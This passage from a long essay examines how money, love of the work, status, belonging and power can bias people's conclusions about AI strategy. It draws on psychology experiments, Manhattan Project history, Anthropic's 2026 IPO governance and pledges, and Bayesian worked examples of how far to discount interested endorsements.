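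### Is it motivated reasoning?

Psychologists disagree about how much of this counts as "motivated reasoning". Kunda's 1990 case for it rested partly on her own experiment, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while men's coffee habits made no such difference. The natural explanation is that the heavy drinkers did not want the claim to be true, but a woman who has drunk six cups a day for years and feels well also has some evidence that an occasional drinker lacks, so she could reasonably be harder to convince.

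Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments can't separate political bias from reasonable use of prior beliefs. In a typical one, people rate the quality of a study that appears either to support gun control or to undermine it. Supporters of gun control give higher ratings to the version that agrees with them. Researchers assign the versions at random, but changing the result changes both whether it suits readers' politics and whether it fits what they already believed. Someone with good reason to think a claim is false should be more doubtful of a study that supports it, just as a cook should distrust an oven thermometer that reads 5 degrees while the roast is burning. Combining many such experiments doesn't help, since they share the same flaw.

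Andrew Little, a political scientist, shows how deep the problem goes in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). "Bayesian updating" means revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. An unbiased person multiplies the odds she started with by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Now suppose that another person would like the claim to be true, and settles on a belief that trades off accuracy against comfort. In a simple model of this trade-off, the wish adds a constant v:

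log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + v

Suppose a wishful thinker starts at even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. He should end at 2 to 1, or 67%, but his wish multiplies the odds by 1.5, so he ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. An unbiased person who started at 60%, or 1.5 to 1, would also end at 75%, and the two would still agree after any further evidence. Asking for their opinions beforehand wouldn't distinguish them either, because his wish would already have moved his first answer to 60%. Every wishful thinker of this kind gives the same answers as some unbiased person who started with a different opinion.

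The result means that nobody can tell whether Oliver is biased just by watching him react to arguments about the opera. But researchers can still find the bias in groups, for example by asking questions on which people's starting opinions should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler first asked people for an answer that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then sent them a message saying that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, and asked them to judge whether the message came from a reliable source. Since both messages should have seemed equally likely to them, neither should have affected their trust in the source. But they trusted the message more when it suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration and climate change.

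The other way is to assign the stake at random. If a draw decides who argues for the government, the two groups start with the same opinions on average, so a difference in their conclusions can't come from what they believed before. This criticism therefore doesn't apply to the experiments on lawyers, forensic experts and debaters, but it does apply to many of the well-known political ones.

They still leave open whether a *wish* causes the bias. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because Engel and Glöckner found that the bias persisted after people had given up their role and no longer had a reason to want their side to win. On this view, someone who builds a case gradually fits the facts together until they seem to support it, and that impression lasts. The finding is a good argument against money as the motive but a weaker one against motives in general, since a person who has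 just defended a position in public may still want to have been right.

The students in Spamann's exercise gained nothing if their side won, but they still leaned strongly towards it. Arguing for something may therefore be enough to bias a person. Spamann thinks it makes little practical difference to a lawyer's clients whether the bias comes from wanting a result or from arguing for it, since they get bad predictions either way. It matters more for Lewis's heuristic, because if arguing is enough, one should suspect people who have spent years making a case for free as well as people who stand to gain.

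Clever people are not obviously more prone to motivated reasoning than others, although Kunda's account might suggest they are. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical skill and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. An earlier, much-cited experiment had found that the most numerate people were the most polarised.

### From lawsuits to AI strategy

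Ambiguity seems to make the bias worse, and AI strategy is highly ambiguous. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that bargainers' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side more when the dispute was more complicated. Murrie's experts disagreed most on the scale that left most to their judgement. Someone deciding whether the world needs another frontier lab has to guess how rivals and governments will react, how hard alignment will be, and what would happen without her. She can find respectable arguments for opposing answers to most of these questions.

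The founder of an AI company also gets less feedback than the lawyers in California did. They received a verdict at the end of each case and still did not seem to learn from it. She may wait decades to find out whether founding the company was wise, and she will never see what would have happened if she hadn't.

The sizes of the effects are much harder to apply to founders. A 30-point gap in predictions about one insider-trading case doesn't justify taking 30 points off a founder's credence. The right discount depends on how likely she was to reach her conclusion if it were true and if it were false. The law students had no earlier opinion on the case and spent less than an hour on it, while a founder may have thought about AI for ten years. Long reflection could reduce her bias or entrench it, and a comparison between 40 minutes and five days can't show which. No experiment has randomly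 assigned people a stake as large as a billion-dollar company to measure how it changes their beliefs.

The students were also assigned their stakes at random, whereas founders choose theirs. The 1995 experiment is more useful here than its size suggests, because it supports the point that the order of events matters. A founder who made up her mind about AI before she had any prospect of running a company is like the students who read the file before they learned their side. Once the company exists, she has a stake in each new question, such as whether to train a larger model, whether a competitor is more reckless than she is, and whether a proposed law would do more harm than good. Her early opinions may therefore be sounder than her later ones, even if she has learned a great deal in between.

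If a strategist says she has thought hard about her own incentives and corrected for them, that is weak reassurance, because the forensic experts also thought they were unaffected. A written list of the strongest points against her plan would be better evidence, particularly if she made it before deciding, though practising lawyers with real clients benefited little from making such lists.

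## What besides money can bend a strategic conclusion?

An AI founder who owned no shares could still be swayed by love of the work, the standing it gives her, loyalty to her colleagues, or a wish to be the one who decides. The debaters who were randomly assigned a side also came to believe in it without being paid to. Money gets most of the attention because it is easy to count, for example by multiplying the shares listed in a company's filings by their price.

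### Love of the work

People who love a kind of work want it to be worth doing, and they also want to see how it turns out. That curiosity can keep a project going after the case for it has weakened. The best-known description comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In April 1954 a government board questioned him about his loyalty and his advice on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In testimony reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), he said that people who come across a "technically sweet" idea build it first, and leave the debate over its use until they know it works.

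Oppenheimer thought this had been true of the atomic bomb, but he was explaining a change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists he chaired unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". By 1951 physicists, above all Edward Teller, had found a much better design. Oppenheimer told the board he could not well imagine the committee writing in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by 1951. In its later reports the committee dealt with how to get on with the work, and never mentioned the moral and political issues again.

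A better design doesn't make a weapon less evil, so it shouldn't have overcome a purely moral objection. But there are more innocent explanations for the committee's change of advice. President Truman had ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, so the committee no longer had to advise on whether to do it. And if Americans could find a good design, so could the Soviets. Oppenheimer had come to think that the United States probably couldn't have stopped them. He also had a reason to stress how much he had liked the new design, because his accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. His remark is good evidence that scientists feel this pull, but weaker evidence that the pull is what changed the committee's advice.

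Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, made a similar admission with less to gain. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him talking at the Royal Society in London with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

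By Hinton's own account, love of the work affected what he did, but not what he thought of its consequences. He did not claim that his research was best for the world, so there was no convergence to be suspicious of. Lewis's heuristic applies to people who are just as drawn to discovery but do give the usual arguments for their research. Hinton may still have held some convenient beliefs. He told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070, which would have made it easier to continue his work.

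Hinton gave up that comfort in 2023, when he left Google at 75 to speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work (Metz, 2023, *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase a line of Oppenheimer's, but he had stopped doing so.

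Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have made the same discoveries may be partly true. If he and two students had not built the image-recognition system that made him known outside the field in 2012, other groups might soon have built something similar. The excuse is less convincing for the 1970s, when he took up neural networks and few researchers believed in them. If it is true, it reduces his credit for the good his discoveries do as well as his blame for the harm.

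### A project that outlived its reason

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, shows what can happen to a community when the reason for its work disappears. That reason was fear of a German bomb. John Lansdale, an army officer in charge of the project's security, testified at Oppenheimer's hearing that he and his colleagues had believed the Germans were far ahead and that whichever nation got the bomb first would win the war.

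Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He described what followed in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has republished as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

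Almost everyone other than Rotblat stayed on the American-British project. Oppenheimer estimated that Los Alamos had 1,000 or more scientists, and Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls Rotblat the only scientist on the whole project to leave on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

Rotblat drew on conversations before and after he left to explain why others who had also joined because of Germany stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and felt that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought these groups together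 were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat was writing forty years later, and his story makes him look good for leaving. But he admitted that he might behave the same way again in a similar situation, and testimony from Oppenheimer, who stayed, fits his account. Oppenheimer said that the pace at Los Alamos went up after the war with Germany ended, and that he did not think they had ever worked harder than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. He also said he had heard very little talk there about whether to use the bomb.

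Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in his twenties, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had started for a good reason, the danger from Germany, and that his moral failure was to forget it. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider why he was still working on the bomb. This is an extreme form of Lewis's "poor propagation", because Feynman did not notice that he needed new reasons to continue, while Lewis's typical defender of an old cause at least finds some.

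Some of the scientists who stayed did have a serious new reason. The war with Japan was brutal, and a quick end to it would save lives. But they had very little means of checking whether the bomb was needed to end it. Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four scientists that advised the government on using the bomb in the summer of 1945. He told the board that he and the other panelists "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They assumed, in the back of their minds, that an invasion was inevitable, because officials had told them so.

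The scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory got the same news from Germany, but many of them argued against using the bomb. In June 1945 a committee there under James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report on the consequences of using it. Chicago had finished most of its share of the work by then, so its scientists had more time to think and no test of their own to look forward to. The two laboratories also employed different people, so the comparison can't settle the matter, but it is what one would expect if wanting to finish the experiment kept the question from coming up at Los Alamos.

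### Status

A scientist who fears for her career has both income and standing to lose. People whose standing comes from a subject have a reason to think that it matters and that their own opinions on it should count. Lansdale complained at the hearing that the project's scientists were so good at their own work that they wrongly believed they were equally competent at everything else, including army administration and security. He had spent years arguing with them, so he was not neutral.

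Oppenheimer's panel shows how difficult it is to stay modest. He testified that its members told the government that being scientists did not especially qualify them to say how to use the bombs. They then said that a demonstration over a desert was unlikely to impress anyone. They gave that opinion, which counted against the main alternative to bombing a city, before they had seen the bomb explode.

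AI strategy offers the same temptation on a larger scale. A researcher who concludes that AI is the most important technology in history, and that she is one of only a few hundred people who understand it, has also concluded that she is one of the most important people alive. Both conclusions may be right. But if she came to think that AI would be an ordinary technology, or that legislators should make the decisions, she might lose that importance even if her salary stayed the same.

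### Identity and belonging

A view that someone shares with all their friends is hard to give up. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about the dangers of AI, announced that he was leaving the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, and readers argued about whether he should accept equity. One Anthropic employee who joined in attributed their own bias to their social environment, a stable and high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the "inner ring dynamics of being in the know". They thought equity contributed only a tiny fraction of the bias.

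In a 1944 lecture on what he called the "inner ring", the novelist C. S. Lewis warned students that the wish to be on the inside could lead decent people, by small steps, to do bad things. Being on the inside is attractive at a frontier lab because insiders know what the next model can do months before the public does, and a colleague who loses the group's trust may stop hearing about it.

Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, so never thinking about one's equity proves little. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. But the objection also applies to the employee's ranking of influences, because someone who can't observe the effect of equity probably can't compare it with the effect of friendship. The list is more useful as a record of the pressures an insider has noticed than as a measure of their strength.

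Belonging to a group can bend a conclusion even when no one wants a particular answer. If everyone at lunch thinks the company makes the world safer, a newcomer hears the best arguments for that view every day, and hears the arguments against it mostly from people who think they can refute them. If the company mainly hires people who already agree with it, and they then mostly talk to each other, the agreement of five hundred colleagues feels like strong evidence but is much weaker evidence than five hundred separate judgements. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the same is true of circles of AI pessimists.

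Carlsmith had some protection, because he had published many of his views before joining and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he declined to promise that his views wouldn't move closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something true. That is reasonable, but if his views do move, he and his readers will find it hard to tell whether he learned something or came to fit in.

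Loyalty can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Hinton did not sign either of the open letters about AI risk that appeared in the spring of 2023, and told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Outsiders who judge a company by what its staff say about it will therefore tend to view it too favourably, even if nobody inside is deceiving themselves.

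### Power

Power would help a person achieve any goal, so there is always an argument for seeking it. Buterin says this kind of argument clearly fails his test for styles of argument, because "give me power so I can do X" works equally well for any X. A tyrant and a saint could both use it, so a listener learns almost nothing about which of them is speaking.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to control how developers shape the values of AI systems, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and giving grants. This doesn't make its members selfish or their strategies wrong, and Ngo noted that nobody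 gets anything done without some power. But outsiders can't easily tell their motives from ordinary ambition, because the two often lead to the same actions.

Outsiders look at the effect on the balance of power and largely ignore the stated reasons. Ngo considers this a useful habit because people often invent arguments afterwards to justify a grab for power. Eleanor's suspicion of Oliver is much the same, except that she is judging one person rather than a movement.

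He also describes how people can come to seek power without enjoying it. They may feel only responsibility. If they think their job is to *ensure* that AI goes well, they have a reason to control other people, who might be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. Attempts at control provoke resistance, which makes the planners more worried, so they try to gain still more control.

Readers raised good objections. One doubted that anyone had measured whether AI safety seeks power more than movements such as environmentalism do, and Ngo's comparison does seem to rest on impressions. Another argued that asking a government to stop dangerous AI projects isn't a bid for power, because the person asking doesn't end up in charge. Ngo replied that most proposals for regulation would, in effect, let people from the AI safety community decide which models are allowed. The disagreement suggests asking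 of any plan who would make the decisions if it worked.

Other readers raised the same suspicion about Ngo. They said that OpenAI would probably benefit if the AI safety community had less influence, and that Ngo, an OpenAI employee, was advising the community to seek less. They did not accuse him of insincerity, but one suggested that he was still at OpenAI partly because his honest beliefs tended to suit the company. Ngo added a note about his employer.

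Founders who ask for control of their companies face the same problem. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders special voting rights. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, they hold these rights through Founder LLC, whose single share of a special class gives them 50.1% of the votes. They own only about a tenth of the company. The stated aim is to protect Anthropic's safety mission, and this argument has some merit. Ordinary shareholders might punish a company that delayed a profitable model for safety's sake, while founders with a majority can ignore them.

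But founders without a safety mission get extra votes too. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traces the design to Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of military work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Evan Spiegel of Snap, who both have them. Since founders with very different aims want the same arrangement, we can't infer much about a founder's aims from their wanting it. A separate trust controls who sits on Anthropic's board, but whether it would ever overrule the founders doesn't explain why they wanted the votes.

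### Does giving the money away remove the stake?

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained why in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in January, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He wasn't answering a charge of bias, but the promise is an obvious reply to one, because people who plan to give away most of their wealth don't seem to be motivated by money.

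Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. At the $83 a share that the first public investors paid, those holdings are worth about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion for all seven. Giving away 80% would come to about $112 billion and leave each co-founder with about $4 billion, slightly more than the $3.7 billion that Forbes estimated as each one's entire fortune in January.

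A co-founder who keeps the promise therefore still gains 20 cents from every extra dollar of share value. That gain hardly affects personal comfort, since a fifth billion changes very little about anyone's life, but the same was true of the full dollar before the promise. The co-founders are mostly giving up money they could never have spent on themselves.

The founders can also change their minds. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have yet to settle the timing, the amounts or who will receive the money. The pledges are still some evidence, because breaking such a public promise would be humiliating, but they would be much stronger evidence if the founders had already transferred the shares. Anthropic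 itself has done this on a smaller scale, by putting 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund.

Even if the co-founders keep the promise in full, they still have their other stakes. They will enjoy the work as much as before and have the same friends. Their standing may well rise, since deciding where $16 billion of charity goes would make them important in a new way. They could also keep their votes, because the arrangement separates control of the company from ownership of its value.

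The promise also gives them a new and more respectable stake in the company's success. Suppose one of them is deciding whether to stop training a dangerous model, and stopping would halve the share price. The causes they mean to support would lose about $56 billion. She is right to count that as a cost, but it also gives her another reason to favor the convenient answer. The company's growth is now supposed to be good for safety and for charity as well as for her, which makes it look more like Oliver's opera. Canelakes (2026) observes in *Voluntary, revocable* that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. Anyone who cares about the giving therefore has a reason to want the price to rise.

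### What personal fit can justify

People who conclude that they should do what they love are often right, because people tend to practise what they enjoy and get better at what they practise. A gifted engineer who forced herself to become a mediocre lobbyist because lobbying seemed more important could easily do less good. So some convergence between what people enjoy and what they should do is real, and Lewis allowed for it when he criticised people who never changed career.

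Personal fit can justify choosing the job a researcher already prefers. Treat the good she does as the value of the work multiplied by how productive she is at it. Suppose each unit of work is worth 2 in a government job and 1 at an AI lab, and she would produce one unit in government but three at the lab. She would do 2 units of good in government and 3 at the lab, so she should go to the lab even though each unit of government work is worth more. It would be unfair to call that conclusion suspicious just because she also prefers the lab.

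Now suppose the lab makes the world more dangerous, so that each unit of work there is worth −1 and she would do 3 units of harm. Her talent makes the result worse, because fit affects the size of her impact but not whether it is good or bad. Carlsmith similarly argues that, to a first approximation, each employee of an organisation that does net harm strengthens whatever it is already doing. He allows for exceptions, such as a safety researcher whose own work pushes the other way. A founder can't easily use that exception, because the whole company is her work.

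Fit can therefore help someone choose between jobs on worthwhile projects, but it can't show that a project should exist. The Los Alamos physicists were as well suited to building a bomb in 1945 as they had been in 1943, but that didn't help anyone decide whether a bomb was still needed. Rotblat's later career took into account both fit and the worth of the project. He remained a nuclear physicist, but he wanted to choose for himself how people would use his work, so he turned to medical applications and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital.

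A founder can check whether her love of the work has swayed her by imagining that equally able people would run the company while she spent the next ten years doing something dull. If she still thinks the company should exist, that love is probably not what persuaded her. If her enthusiasm fades, she should find out why.

She might reasonably answer that the company is worth having only because *she* would run it, since others would be less careful. Her fit is then an argument for the project after all, but it now rests on character instead of skill. Others can check skill fairly easily, because a model either trains successfully or doesn't, but nobody can check in advance how careful she will be when caution would mean losing the lead. She is badly placed to judge that herself. Anyone who wanted the power, the status or the interesting work would also like to believe that "it has to be us."

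## How far should a self-serving conclusion lower one's credence in it?

A founder who believes "it has to be us" only because she wanted to run an AI company could still be right. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If Eleanor proved that Oliver argues for the opera only because he loves it, she would have shown nothing about the opera's effect on human welfare.

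Lewis agrees, but he thinks Eleanor should still take the bias into account. People usually treat someone's assertion of a claim as some evidence for it, and bias weakens that evidence. In his example, a Christian apologist argues to an undecided friend that the balance of reason clearly favours God's existence. She has probably slanted the evidence towards her side, so the friend should discount her arguments somewhat, even if he finds them persuasive.

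### Taking someone's word and checking their steps

How far to lower one's credence depends on how much of the case rests on the speaker's word. If Oliver says only that he has looked into the question and the opera came out best, his word is Eleanor's only evidence, and his bias affects all of it. If he gave her a mathematical proof, his love of the opera wouldn't matter once she had checked every line.

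Most arguments about strategy mix claims that a reader can check with claims that rest largely on the author's word. Suppose a founder argues that other companies will build dangerous AI whatever she does, that they would copy a successful rival's safety practices, and that her own company would stay careful under pressure. Eleanor can see what other companies are building and look for past cases of companies copying a rival's precautions. But Eleanor has little besides the founder's word that the company would stay careful, so she should discount that claim most.

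Going through the steps won't show her what the founder left out. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a juror may sensibly discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose the expert, even without suspecting the expert of bias. Advocates select arguments in the same way, like the clever arguer who left out the signs for box A. Nothing an author leaves out can overturn a valid proof. But whether something is best overall depends on everything that counts for or against it, so ten true points in favour of the opera may mean little if there are thirty against.

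Eleanor can look for the missing points herself, if she has time. When she doesn't, Lewis thinks it can be reasonable to ignore a very partisan source, partly because the size of a bias is hard to estimate and a wrong estimate would mislead her. But he thinks she should usually keep talking to Oliver. She may be mistaken about his bias, and a biased person can still know useful things. Her own view of the question also affects whom she considers biased, so if she discounts people too readily, she will end up hearing only from those who agree with her.

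### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose Eleanor has a 30% credence, or odds of 3 to 7, that a project is good for the world. An impartial assessor endorses 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. An endorsement is four times as probable if the project is good, so its likelihood ratio is 4. When the assessor endorses this project, Eleanor multiplies her odds by 4 to get 12 to 7, or about 63%.

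Now suppose the assessor would profit from the project, and that people in this position endorse 95% of good projects and 60% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so the endorsement raises her credence only from 30% to 40%. If the assessor would endorse any project, the ratio is 1 and her credence should stay at 30%.

The stake has the opposite effect on a rejection, which counts for more because the interested assessor has a reason not to give it. He rejects only 5% of good projects but 40% of bad ones, so his rejection would lower her credence to 5%, while an impartial rejection would lower it to 10%.

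| Assessor | Endorses good projects | Endorses bad projects | Credence after endorsement | Credence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Would gain from the project | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Would lose from the project | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Endorses everything | 100% | 100% | 30% | never rejects |

Every credence in the table started at 30%. Learning that an endorser has a stake moves Eleanor back towards 30%, but not below it. A barber who tells every customer that they need a haircut gives them no reason to think that they don't, and likewise praise from someone who profits from the project is no evidence that the project is bad.

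The size of the discount depends mostly on how often interested people endorse bad projects. If they endorsed 40% of the bad ones instead of 60%, their endorsement would raise her credence to 50%. If they endorsed 80%, it would raise it to only 34%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed list of which projects were good.

The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a product worked, which gives a rough idea of a realistic discount. Suppose that half of all drugs work, that sponsors test equally good drugs, and that other studies get a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result from one of these other studies would raise a credence of 30% to 63%. A favourable result from a sponsored study would raise it to only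 42% if all the extra favourable results were for drugs that don't work, or to 54% if they were spread evenly between drugs that work and drugs that don't. A fairly modest difference in how often studies are favourable can therefore take away much of a study's value as evidence.

### When credence should fall below the starting point

A self-serving case can still lower Eleanor's credence below 30% if she learns more than that someone endorsed the project, for example that the case is weak. Suppose an able advocate with a lot to gain has spent years on the argument, and that such advocates end up with a weak case for 10% of good projects and 60% of bad ones. If this advocate's case is weak, Eleanor's credence should fall from 30% to about 7%, because the advocate would probably have found a better argument if the project were good.

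A weak case from someone who hardly tried is much less damaging. Suppose careless advocates build strong cases for half of good projects and a fifth of bad ones. A weak case from one of them would lower Eleanor's credence only to 21%. So an advocate's motivation makes a strong case less impressive and a weak one more damning. Eleanor needs to be sure she has seen the best case, because a company may publish a simplified version for the public or withhold its best evidence from competitors.

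Eleanor's credence should also fall if the advocate avoided an easy test. Suppose a founder could easily have asked outside experts to look for flaws in the plan and published what they found. If 60% of founders with good plans do this but only 20% of those with bad plans do, the lack of a review should lower Eleanor's credence that the plan is good from 30% to 18%. But if hardly any founders commission such reviews, the lack of one should barely change her credence.

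Motivated stopping, the failing that Lewis found in defenders of old causes, is harder to interpret. If someone stopped looking after one respectable argument without knowing what else he would have found, Eleanor can't infer that there was evidence against his conclusion. She should treat his case as covering only what he examined, and use her own estimate for the rest. If he stopped because he had begun to suspect that he would find such evidence, her estimate should be lower.

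In other cases, Eleanor's credence was already too high because it relied on the advocate's word. Suppose she began at 30%, heard an assessor she took to be impartial, and moved to 63%. If she later learns that he had a stake in the project, she should drop to 40%, or to 30% if he would have endorsed anything. This is a large drop from 63%, but it does not take her below her original 30%.

Few people keep track of where their confidence came from. A journalist who has spent years talking to a company's staff, investors and friends may be 60% confident that the company does good, and regard this as her own opinion. If she then gives the founder's latest speech no weight and stays at 60%, she has discounted too little, because much of that confidence came from the founder's side. She should go back to what she would have thought without their influence.

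### Why a hundred interested people are not a hundred witnesses

Assessors with the same stake tend to make the same mistakes, so their combined endorsements are weaker evidence than they would be if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, ten endorsements that each multiply the odds by about 1.6 would together multiply them by 99 and raise Eleanor's credence from 30% to 98%.

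An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains the difference between random error and bias with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten at random may get too many reds, but this error shrinks as they draw more. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, the sample may be wrong in a consistent direction, and drawing more may not help. A person who always draws from the top will keep seeing too many reds.

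In a simple model, endorsements from many people who share a stake may add little to the first. Suppose that in half of all cases the stake decides everything, and everyone who shares it endorses the project whether it is good or bad. In the other half, they each judge for themselves, and endorse 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Each person then endorses 95% of good projects and 60% of bad ones, like the interested assessor in the table. One endorsement takes Eleanor's credence to 40%, and a second raises it only to 43%. If she asks ten people and all endorse the project, her credence should be 37%, lower than it was after two. If she asks a hundred and all endorse it, her credence should be back at 30%.

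When everyone with a stake in a project endorses it, their perfect agreement suggests that the stake decided the matter. If a hundred people each had an independent one in ten chance of rejecting a good project, they would all endorse it only about once in 38,000 times. A few dissenters would make the other endorsements far more believable, since they would show that members of the group were judging for themselves. The model is crude, because a stake usually influences people's judgment by degrees instead of deciding it entirely or not at all. But it explains why Eleanor shouldn't be much impressed when everyone who works on a project agrees that it is worthwhile.

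Agreement between sources is strong evidence when each would have gone wrong in a different way. *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, by Castellani, discusses an example from physics. Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms on the grounds that thirteen different procedures gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. A fault in one procedure would be unlikely to recur in the others, so it would have been an extraordinary coincidence if all thirteen were wrong in the same way.

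People with opposite stakes are the nearest equivalent in arguments about strategy. If Eleanor hears endorsements from one person who would gain from the project and one who would lose from it, and their errors are independent, her credence should rise from 30% to 84%. Two more endorsements from people who would gain would raise it far less. Courts rely on something similar when lawyers argue for opposite sides under agreed rules. A review in Public Discourse of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book about bias uses trials to illustrate his point that a whole can be unbiased even when its parts are very biased.

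### What counts as evidence of bias

All these calculations assume that Eleanor knows who is biased. In practice, people often decide that others are biased because they disagree with them. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from some norm or standard of correctness, as when a referee's mistakes keep favouring one team. Someone who is sure of her politics will therefore see her opponents as biased, because she will think they keep making mistakes in the same direction. According to Public Discourse, Kelly thinks that two equally informed people with opposite politics are each bound to see the other this way.

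If Eleanor thinks Oliver is biased only because she is sure he is wrong about the opera, his supposed bias gives her no further reason to ignore him. Ballantyne calls ignoring him on that basis a dogmatic dismissal and points out that it would let people ignore anyone who disagreed with them, including those who know much more than they do.

He borrows a better example from another philosopher, David Christensen. At a school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion for a reason that doesn't depend on how well you think Aksel played. Oliver's case is similar if Eleanor knows that he loved the opera before he thought about human welfare.

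But Ballantyne argues that even this reasoning needs care, because Aksel's father might be a professional judge of such contests, trained to set aside his feelings for his own students. People tend to look for what might bias an opponent and seldom for what might correct the bias. They also sometimes overestimate how biased others are. So Ballantyne thinks that people are entitled to dismiss their opponents less often than they suppose, and should hold many of their controversial opinions with less confidence.

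Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), is less worried about treating opponents as biased, and thinks reason may sometimes even require it. He also makes a gloomier point, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as the rich getting richer. People with accurate views on a subject tend to be good judges of which other sources to trust, which makes their views more accurate still. People with biased views trust the wrong sources and become less accurate, though they would presumably also feel that they were learning.

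### When the conclusion is one's own

If a founder knew how much her wishes had multiplied her odds, she could correct for them by dividing by the same number, but she can only guess at it. If she is 75% confident that her company does good, and thinks it equally likely that her wishes had no effect or that they multiplied her odds by 4, her confidence should be somewhere between 43% and 75%, and the average is 59%.

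But she will probably think the effect was small. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency of people to see much more bias in others than in themselves. One cause is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. They usually find no sign of bias there, because they can observe their conclusions but not the process that produced them. They do remember how hard they tried to be fair. In experiments, people still saw more bias in others than in themselves even when they could read or hear what the others had been thinking and feeling.

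In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that looking inward is *necessarily* an unreliable way to check for one's own bias. This may be because a person who wants to believe that her company does good also wants to believe that she reached this conclusion fairly.

Ballantyne compares the problem to hypoxia, the shortage of oxygen in the brain that affects people flying small aircraft at high altitude. Their reasoning gets worse but still seems good to them. When the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied the condition in a steel chamber, two of them meant to stay for an hour at very low pressure. Onlookers saw that they were blue and could hardly stand, and let some air back in. The notes the two were keeping record their indignation that "some bastard has turned tap", and become easier to read as the pressure rises.

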